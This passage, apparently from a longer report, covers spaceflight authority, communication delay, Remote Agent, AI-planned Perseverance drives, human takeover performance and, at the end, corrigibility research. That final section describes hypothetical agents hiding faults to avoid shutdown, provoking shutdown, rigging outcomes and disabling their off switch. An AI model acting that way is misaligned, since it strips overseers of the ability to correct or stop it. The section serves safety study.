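Controllers in Houston could restart Starliner's thrusters because they saw the result of each attempt almost at once. They can't work this way when a spacecraft is farther from Earth or has no working radio link, whatever their formal authority. Space programs therefore have to decide in advance whether the crew or the ground has higher authority, and what the crew and the software may do while the ground can't act.

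### How the crew and the ground rank

Project Mercury's planners proposed giving the astronaut a veto over mission control. According to *Management Learns Its Limits*, a chapter from a history of the program, their January 1960 training proposal required ground commands to go "through or with the concurrence of the pilot" as long as he was conscious. Vostok's designers, by contrast, locked the pilot's controls. The Mercury document was a plan for training controllers, so it doesn't prove that they followed the rule on every flight.

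The current American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1214—Space Flight*, give the ground more authority. On the International Space Station, the flight director directs the mission and the station commander carries it out on board. The commander may change the crew's routine without asking in order to deal with a contingency or do urgent safety work. If anyone questions this use of authority, the matter goes to the flight director as soon as practical. Astronauts also need the flight director's permission to alter equipment, unless a person or the station is in immediate danger.

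On NASA's other missions, except commercially licensed flights, the commander has "absolute authority" to take whatever action he or she thinks necessary to protect the people on board and the spacecraft. The commander normally answers to the flight director, but not in an emergency.

Mercury's proposal covered every ground command, including routine ones. Under the current rules, the ground normally directs the flight, and the commander's independent authority applies mainly in emergencies. This arrangement suits a station that controllers run mostly from Earth, where approving each command would take up much of the crew's day. But the rules do not define an emergency, so a commander who is out of contact has to decide alone whether one exists.

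### Nauka's thrusters

People with authority over a spacecraft can't exercise it if they can't send commands. Russia's Nauka laboratory module docked with the space station at 9:29 a.m. Eastern time on 29 July 2021. At 12:45 p.m. its thrusters began firing, and the station lost control of its orientation for about 47 minutes, according to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021). Vladimir Solovyov, who directed flights for the Russian segment, said a brief software failure had caused Nauka to carry out a command to fire its engines as if it were leaving the station.

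NASA flight director Zebulon Scoville explained that controllers could not turn off Nauka's thrusters right away because they had not yet set up a way to command the module through the station. They had to wait about 70 minutes until it next passed over Russia, according to *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021). If he was counting from the start of the firing, the station regained control more than 20 minutes before anyone could have sent Nauka a command to stop.

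In the meantime, controllers pushed back with the thrusters they could command, first those on the Zvezda module and then those on a docked Progress cargo ship, which had more leverage. NASA maintained that the crew were never in danger, but Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency for the first time in his career. He said afterwards he was happy to see the solar panels and radiators still attached.

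The station turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, as Bateman (2021) reported a week later. NASA had first reported 45 degrees. A NASA spokesperson told Gizmodo (2021) that controllers had given that figure while Nauka's thrusters were still firing.

NASA's deep-space rules did not apply to Nauka, but they address this gap because Bayt kept the crew's stop command in force after docking. With that command, the station's crew could have tried to stop Nauka at once, although the faulty software might not have carried it out. An inhibit that disabled the thrusters after docking would not have depended on that software, but it would have to be removable in case the module needed to leave in a hurry.

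### What the delay to Mars allows

Nauka's controllers had to wait for the station to come around the Earth. A crew near Mars would face delays because of its distance from Earth. A signal traveling at the speed of light takes 1.2 seconds to reach the Moon but 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* (2020).

Let *d* be this one-way time, *h* the time controllers need to work out an answer, and *a* the time the crew need to carry it out. Earth can help only if

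2*d* + *h* + *a* < time to effect

If *h* and *a* are both zero, the earliest possible answer arrives 6 to 44 minutes after the crew report a problem. If controllers need 15 minutes to think, it arrives after 21 to 59 minutes. The shortest delays are the least likely when a crew is at Mars. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delays for four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. With the crew at Mars, the one-way delay was 15 to 21 minutes, so an answer would take at least 30 to 42 minutes.

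This table compares the earliest answer with the time to effect of several hazards, assuming that controllers reply instantly.

| Hazard | Time to effect | Answer after 6 minutes | Answer after 44 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-inch hole in the space station | 50 seconds | 5 minutes too late | 43 minutes too late |
| Fire that the crew must control within 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes too late | 42 minutes too late |
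| Quarter-inch hole in a cabin the size of Orion's | 17 minutes | 11 minutes to spare | 27 minutes too late |
| Fuel cell with 18 minutes of power left | 18 minutes | 12 minutes to spare | 26 minutes too late |
| One-inch hole in the space station | 52 minutes | 46 minutes to spare | 8 minutes to spare |
| Power fault that drains the batteries in a day | 24 hours | Almost 24 hours to spare | More than 23 hours to spare |

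The leak times are estimates based on the station's figure of 14 hours for a quarter-inch hole. A one-inch hole has 16 times the area, so air escapes about 16 times as fast. Orion's cabin has about 2 percent of the station's volume, so the same hole empties it about 50 times as fast. Leak times for a ship bound for Mars would probably fall between those for Orion and the station.

The table's times for the fire and the day-long power fault are illustrative, and a real fire could develop faster or slower. But if the crew have less than six minutes to control it, help from Earth can't reach them in time, even when Mars is closest to Earth. Bayt requires that the crew be able to reach emergency equipment, such as extinguishers, without tools.

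Apollo 13's fuel cells failed on the way to the Moon in 1970, and the spacecraft lost most of its power. Controllers believed that the crew had 18 minutes to start up the lunar lander and save their navigation data, though saving the data alone normally took about 20. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while the astronauts kept asking questions and confirming steps. In the same emergency at Mars, three questions and answers would have used up all 18 minutes, even with the planet at its closest to Earth. A fault that takes a day to drain the batteries allows about 32 exchanges at the longest delay, so Earth could still lead the repair.

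A Mars crew would also lose contact completely when the Sun came between them and Earth. McBrayer and colleagues expect one outage of two to three weeks per mission. A relay spacecraft sharing Earth's orbit could send signals around the Sun, but this would add about five minutes each way. Robotic missions can suspend their work during such an outage, but a crew has to keep living in the spacecraft. A Mars crew would therefore have to plan for the kind of long silence that a probe's command-loss timer treats as a fault. Clause 4.3.9 provides for this situation by requiring vital functions to work without Earth.

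### Studies of work under delay

Controllers currently do much of the work that a Mars crew would have to take over. More than 80 specialists watch a spacecraft at any moment, according to Parisi and colleagues, who estimated which jobs would move to the crew as the round-trip delay grew:

- At about 3 seconds, the crew have to do the piloting, as they did on Apollo.
- At 5 to 10 seconds, the ground starts to lose the ability to catch the crew's mistakes in time.
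- At one to five minutes, the crew have to make some urgent decisions alone.
- At around 10 minutes, the crew have to handle all immediate responses, while the ground helps with planning and analysis.

Parisi and colleagues based these thresholds on transcripts and records of real incidents, but call the time delays notional. During an Apollo 16 moonwalk, for example, the ground spotted loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and warned his partner before they could snag. Artemis crews on the Moon will probably face round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds, because the communication network adds to the signal's travel time. With that delay, such a warning might come too late.

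They also replayed the station's 2013 cooling failure with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. The crew of four would have had to sort through about 30 alarms. Two crew members would have had to restart the pump while the other two decided which equipment to turn off. Controllers would not have risked sending commands without knowing the spacecraft's current state. During the real failure, four shifts of controllers and engineers worked around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts then replaced the pump on a spacewalk.

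Experiments support the general concern, although most have used shorter delays. In one study on the space station, three crew members and their controllers did six tasks without a delay and four with a 50-second delay, according to I-Connect007. The tasks varied in how critical they were and how new to the crew. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* summarises earlier research as showing that delays of 50 seconds or more harmed well-being, team cohesion and performance.

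Vera (2022) reports that teams in a 2014 experiment by Fischer and Mosier took significantly longer to repair system failures when their messages were delayed. In an earlier study, messages overlapped or arrived out of order, so an answer could reach the crew after the conversation had moved on. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) tested controllers during a simulated 21-day mission. The controllers performed worse on both routine tasks and problems when the one-way delay was 20 minutes.

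This evidence doesn't show how well a trained crew would handle a fast, unfamiliar failure near Mars. The station study had only three crew members, and a 50-second delay still allows a slow conversation. Parisi (2024) found few studies of delays like those at the Moon, and few of how people solve problems at the longest Mars delays. The case for giving the crew authority over urgent decisions is still strong, because the signal delay can be longer than the time available to act, but it is much less certain how many of those decisions four people could make well.

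### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Software could take over some of the work that a small crew can't do. In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, an uncrewed probe for testing new technology. Controllers usually send a probe a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes three parts of the program. One planned tasks to achieve the goals, another turned the tasks into commands, and the third diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft.

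Controllers could choose how much authority to give Remote Agent. It could run an ordinary list of commands, carry out a plan that people had made on Earth, or make its own. After a serious fault, it could put the probe into a safe configuration, make a new plan and resume work by itself. The current European standard allows only people to bring a spacecraft out of safe mode.

All the agent's messages passed through a separate manager in the probe's ordinary flight software, which could cut the agent off and then shut it down. A single command from Earth or from the probe's own fault protection would disable the agent completely. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, write that this tight control helped convince the mission's managers that people could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

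The test began on 17 May. At about seven the next morning, Pacific time, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not stopped the ion engine as planned. Two processes in the part of Remote Agent that issued commands were each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. This deadlock could happen only if the processes reached a certain point in the wrong order, which had never happened in thousands of ground trials.

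The probe was in no apparent danger, so the team had time to investigate. Remote Agent could still carry out simple commands, so they sent it some to learn more about the problem, and then stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause, and they quickly wrote a fix.

The mission's managers decided not to send the fix because engineers had not tested it enough. They let Remote Agent run a new six-hour test on 21 May with the known fault still in it. They judged another deadlock very unlikely, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it happened. Their evidence was limited, since the same ground trials had failed to reveal the fault. Even 3,000 trials without a deadlock would be consistent with a chance of about one in 1,000 per run. But the test was short, and people could still shut the program down.

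The deadlock did not return. A lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state, but the error was harmless and Remote Agent met all its test objectives. Bernard and colleagues concluded that they should have tested the underlying program more thoroughly, using formal methods where appropriate, because timing faults can stay hidden for years. On a crewed ship near Mars, a stalled program might be controlling something more urgent than an ion engine, and a shutdown command from Earth could take 22 minutes to arrive. The crew would need their own off switch and a way to keep essential equipment running after they used it.

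### AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude did this on Earth, using orbital images and slope data.

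Before the rover received the plan, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. They also changed the route slightly, as described in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers planned that section in finer steps. A simulation based only on Claude's data might have missed the problem.

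The check had to come before the drive because the ground could do little once the rover was moving. The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the rover would have travelled about 66 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving a command to stop, even with a continuous radio link. The rover's own navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints. In 2009 another rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand and never got out.

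Claude is far more capable than Remote Agent, but it had less authority. Remote Agent made plans on board and carried them out without waiting for people to approve each one, while Claude only proposed a route. A parked rover can wait for engineers to review its next drive, so the review took little beyond their time. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve their planning time, but two drives are too few to confirm it.

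### Onboard help for crews

A crew in an emergency may not have time for such a review. Software can still help by diagnosing faults, a task that takes up much of the ground's time. ASU News describes a program that worked out the cause of failures, identified the components they affected, and answered questions about which further failure would be worst. A tool like this leaves the decision to people but gives a small crew some of the knowledge they would otherwise have to get from Earth.

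NASA and its partners want AI to do more than plan rover drives. When JPL announced the drives in January 2026, JPL manager Matt Wallace described a future in which rovers, helicopters and drones carry intelligent systems trained on the knowledge of NASA's engineers and astronauts. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the idea, suggests that an AI assistant could monitor astronauts' life support. The rover drives don't test that idea, because the AI worked on Earth and engineers reviewed its plan before the rover moved.

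Bayt leaves each program to decide how far to go toward full independence from Earth. Programs could let onboard software take quick protective steps, such as closing a valve, and have it propose slower repairs for the crew to approve. But requiring approval helps only if the crew can judge the proposal. JPL's engineers had a simulator, extra photographs and a parked rover, while four astronauts facing 30 alarms would have much less time to check a plan. Engineers would therefore have to do more of the checking before launch.

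## How well people perform when they must take over

An override helps only if the person using it does better than the machine would have. Four astronauts facing 30 alarms could have full authority over their ship and still make worse decisions than its software. The evidence on how people perform comes from flight records, simulators and laboratory experiments, each of which leaves out something important.

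### Mercury's malfunctions, flight by flight

In *The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures*, Boynton (1964) reviewed six Mercury orbital flights for NASA and asked what would have happened to each with and without a pilot. He concluded that the success of the four crewed flights was "largely dependent upon the manual control capability of the pilot".

| Flight | Main malfunction | What a pilot did, or could have done | Likely result without a pilot |
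|---|---|---|---|
| MA-4, uncrewed, 1961 | Two small thrusters and a gyroscope circuit failed | Could have steered by hand to save fuel | Finished its single orbit, but lacked the fuel for three |
| MA-5, chimpanzee aboard, 1961 | A small thruster failed | Could have steered by hand to save fuel | Controllers ended it after two of three orbits |
| MA-6, John Glenn, 1962 | Small thrusters failed | Steered by hand | Early return to save fuel |
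| MA-7, Scott Carpenter, 1962 | A horizon sensor gave false readings | Aimed the capsule and fired the braking rockets by hand | Possibly stranded in orbit until supplies ran out |
| MA-8, Wally Schirra, 1962 | A cooling valve in the spacesuit system was partly blocked | Adjusted the valve | Early return, unless the valve had been automatic or under ground control |
| MA-9, Gordon Cooper, 1963 | Short circuits disabled automatic control | Aimed, braked and re-entered by hand | Stranded in orbit until supplies ran out |

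Carpenter's flight is the hardest to judge. His flight plan kept him so busy that nobody clearly recognised the sensor fault until late in the mission. As the braking burn began, the capsule was pointing about 27 degrees to one side. He corrected the error during the burn, but still overshot his landing point by about 250 nautical miles. Boynton estimates that an automatic burn with the same faulty sensor would have overshot by only about 50. That is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the same paper that the miss would undoubtedly have been much greater without the pilot.

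Carpenter's main contribution was making the burn happen at all. The capsule had an interlock that kept the braking rockets from firing until the sensors showed the right orientation, and a faulty sensor might never have shown it. A command from the ground had to pass the same interlock, and only the pilot could bypass it.

Engineers planned for the automatic system to hold the capsule steady during the braking burn on all four crewed orbital flights, but only Schirra's burn went as planned. The system kept his capsule within one degree of the right orientation. Cooper had lost his attitude indicators as well as his autopilot, and his capsule drifted by as much as 9 degrees in pitch and 12 in roll, though he still landed about four miles from the recovery ship. The autopilot was more precise than a very good pilot when it worked, but it failed so often that the pilots were valuable.

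Boynton covered every flight in the series, including Carpenter's miss, whereas collections of rescue stories usually leave out the failures. But his conclusions about what would have happened without a pilot are judgments, made by an engineer at the NASA centre that ran the program. The record covers just four men, whom NASA had selected for flying skill and trained intensively for these failures. It offers little evidence of how a less practised crew would do, or how much a pilot would add to a more reliable machine.

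### A reliability model with an astronaut in it

Before the first crewed orbital flight, NASA tried to calculate the astronaut's contribution. *A Reliability Model and Analysis for Project Mercury* (Wolman and Okano, 1962) describes a study that began in June 1960 and compared a three-orbit flight with and without an astronaut. The study used test results for the equipment. Engineers had recorded 905 discrepancies by July 1960, and the study counted 107 of them as relevant failures.

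The study had no comparable data for the astronaut, so five specialists in human performance each estimated his chance of carrying out every override correctly. They drew on centrifuge experiments where they could, and on crews' performance in fast aircraft. They made one set of estimates for a normal spacesuit and another for a suit that had over-inflated and stiffened. The study averaged the five specialists' estimates and weighted the two sets by how likely each suit condition was.

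The model's basic unit is an automatic system with a backup that the astronaut has to switch on. Let *a* be the chance that the automatic system works, *b* the chance that the backup works, and *c* the chance that the astronaut activates it correctly. The chance that the function succeeds is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) · *b* · *c*

If *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.9, adding the astronaut raises the chance of success from 90 percent to about 98.6 percent. An astronaut who succeeded only one time in ten would still raise it to about 91 percent. In this arrangement the astronaut cannot lower the chance of success, because he acts only after the automatic system has failed.

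Real pilots sometimes override a system that is working. If this happens with probability *w* and always ruins the function, then with the same figures the skilled astronaut is still an improvement when *w* is below about 9.5 percent, but the poor one is an improvement only when *w* is below about 1 percent. The five specialists estimated how well an astronaut would perform the required overrides, and the model did not include unnecessary ones.

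Wolman and Okano published the method without the resulting probabilities and warned readers to treat any such numbers as rough. The study also left out pointing the capsule the right way at night, which the specialists considered much harder than in daylight. Cooper did this in 1963, using stars and features on the ground.

### How pilots rate a vehicle

NASA's handling requirement relies on the Cooper-Harper scale. A test pilot flies a defined task, such as touching down within a certain distance of a target, and then answers three questions:

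- Can the pilot keep control of the vehicle? If not, the score is 10, the worst.
- Can the pilot reach an adequate standard with a tolerable workload? If not, it is 7, 8 or 9.
- Is the vehicle satisfactory without improvement? If not, it is 4, 5 or 6, and if so, 1, 2 or 3.

NASA wants a healthy vehicle to score from 1 to 3, a range engineers call "Level 1". This standard is demanding because it covers the pilot's effort as well as the results. A pilot who lands on target every time, but only by working hard to make up for the vehicle's faults, should rate it worse than 3. Effort matters because a pilot working at full capacity has no attention left for the fuel gauge, the terrain or a second failure.

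NASA has used the scale to compare designs for controlling a lunar lander. In a simulator at Langley Research Center, four test pilots and six astronauts flew the final approach with several types of control and different amounts of turning power, and rated the handling and workload.

A good rating describes a pilot who has already settled into flying. It doesn't measure whether that pilot would notice the automation failing, or how well they would fly in the first seconds after taking control.

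### Piloted landings in simulators

Chua, Feigh and Braun (2010), in *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing*, extrapolated from experiments with pilots to compare people with an automatic landing system. The pilots did as well as the automatic system or better in 18 percent of the relevant cases, and they used more fuel. These comparisons assume that the automation works, so they mostly concern needless takeovers and don't show who would do better once it had failed. They support the concern that a Starship crew who always took over, as Apollo's commanders did, could make a good automatic landing worse.

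Hainley (2011), in *Lunar landing*, calls a switch to manual control graceful if the operator keeps control and stays aware of what the vehicle is doing, without an excessive workload or a drop in flying performance. In the experiment reported in *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013), thirteen people flew a simulated lander that switched from full autopilot to one of three manual modes. After training, each flew 24 approaches, half of which included a change of landing point.

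Each participant flew 24 approaches, so they must soon have learned to expect the switch. In all three modes, a display also guided their steering, and the computer held the lander's orientation when they released the stick. This is a sensible way to compare manual modes, but it is a much easier test than an unexpected failure of the guidance that produces the display. Simulator studies usually have this problem because participants know they will have to take over, probably within the hour, whereas an astronaut might watch an automatic system work perfectly for months before it fails.

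### What happens when people stop practising the decision

More automation could make people better at a task overall but worse at taking over when the automation fails. This idea is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

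The 2014 analysis ranked automation by how much of the work it did. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it can do each of these with more or less human involvement. For every experiment, the researchers calculated how closely the ranking of automation matched the ranking of results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (exactly the same). They then averaged these correlations:

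| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |

The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so −0.90 is a weak basis for design. A plausible explanation for the trade-off is that people who only watch don't have to keep up with the situation as they would if they chose the actions themselves.

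One of the 18 experiments concerned space work. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* reports tests of a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal conditions. More automation was correlated with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer awareness, and each correlation was the strongest possible.

In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students. Astronauts are chosen for how they perform under pressure and drilled in handling failures, so the effect might be smaller for them. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory results of this kind can predict performance in complex systems. When they tested trained operators in a nuclear power plant scenario, they found no sign of the trade-off, and awareness, as they measured it, improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues replied that the plant's equipment failed in that test while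 the automation kept helping the operators. They also pointed out that the operators reported feeling less involved as automation increased. Their objection about the failures is strong, but, as they acknowledge, nobody has yet shown how large the effect is in well-trained people doing complicated real work.

Newer research complicates the advice to automate less. In an air traffic control simulation published in 2025, 192 participants worked with software that highlighted aircraft in conflict, software that resolved the conflicts, or both. The automation failed once. When only the resolving software failed, participants who also had highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those without it, and fewer of them missed the failure. But when participants had only highlighting and it failed, the share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher than among those whose resolving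 software had failed. They had apparently let the highlighting direct their attention. A modest aid can therefore leave people less able to catch a failure than a more powerful one if they rely on the modest aid to notice problems.

Two other recent reviews are broadly consistent with the 2014 results, though neither tests the same trade-off. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, reports a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* reviews adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. This automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People trusted it more appropriately when they could see what had triggered a shift.

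### Columbia's landing in March 1982

On the Shuttle's third flight, STS-3, an experienced and well-trained pilot had to take over from the automation late in the approach. Commander Jack Lousma was to let an automatic system fly Columbia's approach to White Sands, New Mexico, and then land it himself, because engineers had not yet written the touchdown software.

Lousma (2010), in *Edited Oral History Transcript*, recalled flying Columbia by hand from just below the speed of sound and engaging the automatic system at about 15,000 feet, at exactly 285 knots. The system held the glide path well but mishandled the speed brakes, the tail panels that open to slow the vehicle. It closed them, and Columbia sped up. Lousma was about to take over the brakes when he felt them open again, so he waited. They then slowed Columbia too much, so the software closed them at 4,000 feet, about 1,500 feet higher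 than a pilot would have. Columbia came out of its pull-up much faster than on a normal manual approach. The simulator had not prepared him for this because its landing software differed from the orbiter's.

The sources disagree about how high Columbia was when Lousma took control. Lousma put it at 150 to 200 feet. SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003), which reproduces a 1992 NASA entry, gives a scheduled takeover at 125 feet, and AmericaSpace's *‘Just Unreal What It Had Done’* (2017) gives 500 feet. On the shallow final glide path, at 285 knots, Columbia would have lost 125 feet in about 10 seconds and 200 feet in about 16. In that time Lousma had to get the feel of the controls, deal with the extra speed and land a glider that could not make a second attempt.

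NASA's entry records that the automatic system handed Columbia over on the right path and with the right energy, but that Lousma struggled to get "into the loop" and the landing became uncomfortable. Lousma's account puts more of the blame on the software. Neither account is neutral, because Lousma was speaking 28 years later about his own landing and the entry argued for full automatic landing. On either account, the handover came at a bad moment. Lousma had been flying by hand less than two minutes earlier, and even that short break seems to have made the landing harder.

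On STS-3, the automatic system flew the long approach and the pilot took over for the most difficult few seconds. NASA's entry recommended developing and testing the automatic system all the way to a stop on the runway, which would have removed the late handover. Giving the pilot control at a much higher altitude would also have removed it.

Control also passed to the crew by accident on STS-3. According to the *STS-3 GNC Post Flight Report*, which covers guidance, navigation and control, the commander bumped the stick while Columbia was automatically turning to the correct orientation for re-entry. This switched the autopilot to manual for a single computing cycle, which cancelled the manoeuvre. The crew apparently didn't notice for four or five minutes, so during that time neither they nor the autopilot were carrying it out. They were watching a display on which the angle kept changing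 as Columbia moved around the Earth, which made the manoeuvre seem to be continuing. They had time to spare and restarted it.

### When a takeover works

To take over successfully, a crew needs enough time, practice and information, and a vehicle that a person can control. Lacking any one of these can make the takeover fail, even if the other three are in place. If the crew has a 95 percent chance of having each one, and the four are independent, a takeover succeeds about 81 percent of the time. If the chance of having enough information falls to 20 percent, the total falls to about 17 percent, and more practice would barely raise it.

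A pilot who must take over needs enough time to recognise the problem, decide to step in, take the controls and settle into flying before the hardest part of the task. Starliner's crew had that time because they were coasting more than 200 metres from the station and controllers could test one thruster at a time.

The Mercury flights show the value of practice. After separating from its rocket, the capsule had to turn around. The automatic system used 5.8 pounds of fuel for the turn on Glenn's flight, while Carpenter used 1.6 pounds turning by hand. Schirra rehearsed the turn on a trainer, then flew it slowly and used 0.3 pounds. Practice also has to be recent and on a simulator that matches the real vehicle, which Lousma's did not.

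Crews taking over need information from a source other than the system that has failed. In a NASA simulation of lunar landings, pilots touched down within a metre of the target whether or not their displays included images of the terrain. But when experimenters introduced navigation failures without warning, pilots who could see images from infrared and laser sensors were significantly better at detecting the failures than those who had only stored terrain images or none. Tsibliyev had no independent check on his ship's speed before it hit Mir.

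The Shuttle needed changes before pilots could land it reliably by hand. Powers reports in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* that early landing tests revealed a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation. This happens when a vehicle responds late to the stick, so the pilot's corrections arrive out of step and make the swings larger, and trying harder can make them worse. NASA changed its procedures to make landing easier, and engineers added a filter that adjusted the stick's effect to limit any oscillation, so even in manual control the pilot depended on software to keep the vehicle flyable.

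## Corrigibility and the limits of the comparison with spacecraft

The filter that limited a Shuttle pilot's inputs followed a rule written by engineers, and it had no goals for an override to interfere with. Research on corrigibility deals with machines that people have given goals, and enough ability to plan around an interruption that might prevent them from achieving those goals.

### The conditions for corrigibility

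In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask that a system accept correction and not deceive its overseers. They also ask that it repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage, and that it preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

To study this mathematically, they reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. They wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

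- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

It is hard to remove an agent's incentive to prevent shutdown without giving it an incentive to cause shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for normal work and 2 for shutting down, and there is a 50 percent chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button, so it can expect 6 points. If hiding a fault lowers its score for normal work to 9 but cuts the chance of shutdown to 10 percent, it can expect 8.3 points, so it hides the fault. If shutting down earned 15 points instead, the agent would gain by provoking people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing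 something harmful.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalizing an agent for deception. The agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition had missed. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

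### Utility indifference and interruptible learners

One way to remove the incentive is to give the agent exactly as much utility for shutting down as it expected from continuing. Stuart Armstrong proposed this technique, called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent designed this way shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any progress on its normal goal just to change the chance of a press. They also prove that the technique fails in two ways.

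Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves as if nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery. It will not do even a second of extra work to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation cancels any loss from leaving the machinery running. People could then shut down the agent but have no way to stop the machines it had started.

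The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points if the button is not pressed. The compensation for shutdown rises to match, so the agent prefers to build the arm even though the coin is no more likely to land heads. With more power, such an agent might respond to bad luck by doing damage until people shut it down.

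Later work found further limits. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of utility indifference that calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches a situation where people can press the button. That agent can still gain by avoiding the situation. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that utility indifference can work under certain assumptions, such as that people remain vigilant and can still shut down everything the agent has built. But these assumptions include much of what a corrigible design is supposed to guarantee.

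Interruptions can also distort what a machine learns. If people stop a warehouse robot whenever it takes a short cut past workers, it may learn to take the short cut only where nobody can reach the switch. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 as safe interruptibility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises their result, which is that certain learning methods find the same best behaviour as they would without interruptions, given some limits on how often people interrupt. This doesn't settle whether the best behaviour for a given goal includes leaving the switch alone.

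### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model that choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is designed to maximise value for the human but is unsure what the human values. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

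0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the human stops the bad actions and allows the good ones, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The human then allows only a share 1 − *e* of the good actions and lets through a share *e* of the bad ones:

8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

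Deferring beats acting alone when 8 − 12*e* is more than 4, so *e* must be below one third. If waiting takes away 1 point, the limit falls to one quarter. If it takes away 4 points or more, deferring is no better than acting alone, even with a perfect overseer.

The robot has an incentive to keep its off switch because it can learn from the human's decision. A human who switches it off has probably seen that the action is bad. If people pressed the switch at random, waiting for their decision would never be better than acting on the robot's own best guess. The incentive therefore depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child a big red off switch.

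The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. This table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the chance that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4 | 8 | 33 percent |
| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 percent |

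Treating both kinds of mistake as equally likely is a simplification. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the original payoffs, deferring would then remain the better choice until the human wrongly stopped about 37 percent of good actions and allowed about 26 percent of bad ones.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human values, it might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere, and decide for itself whether to go ahead.

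### Who should estimate the overseer's errors

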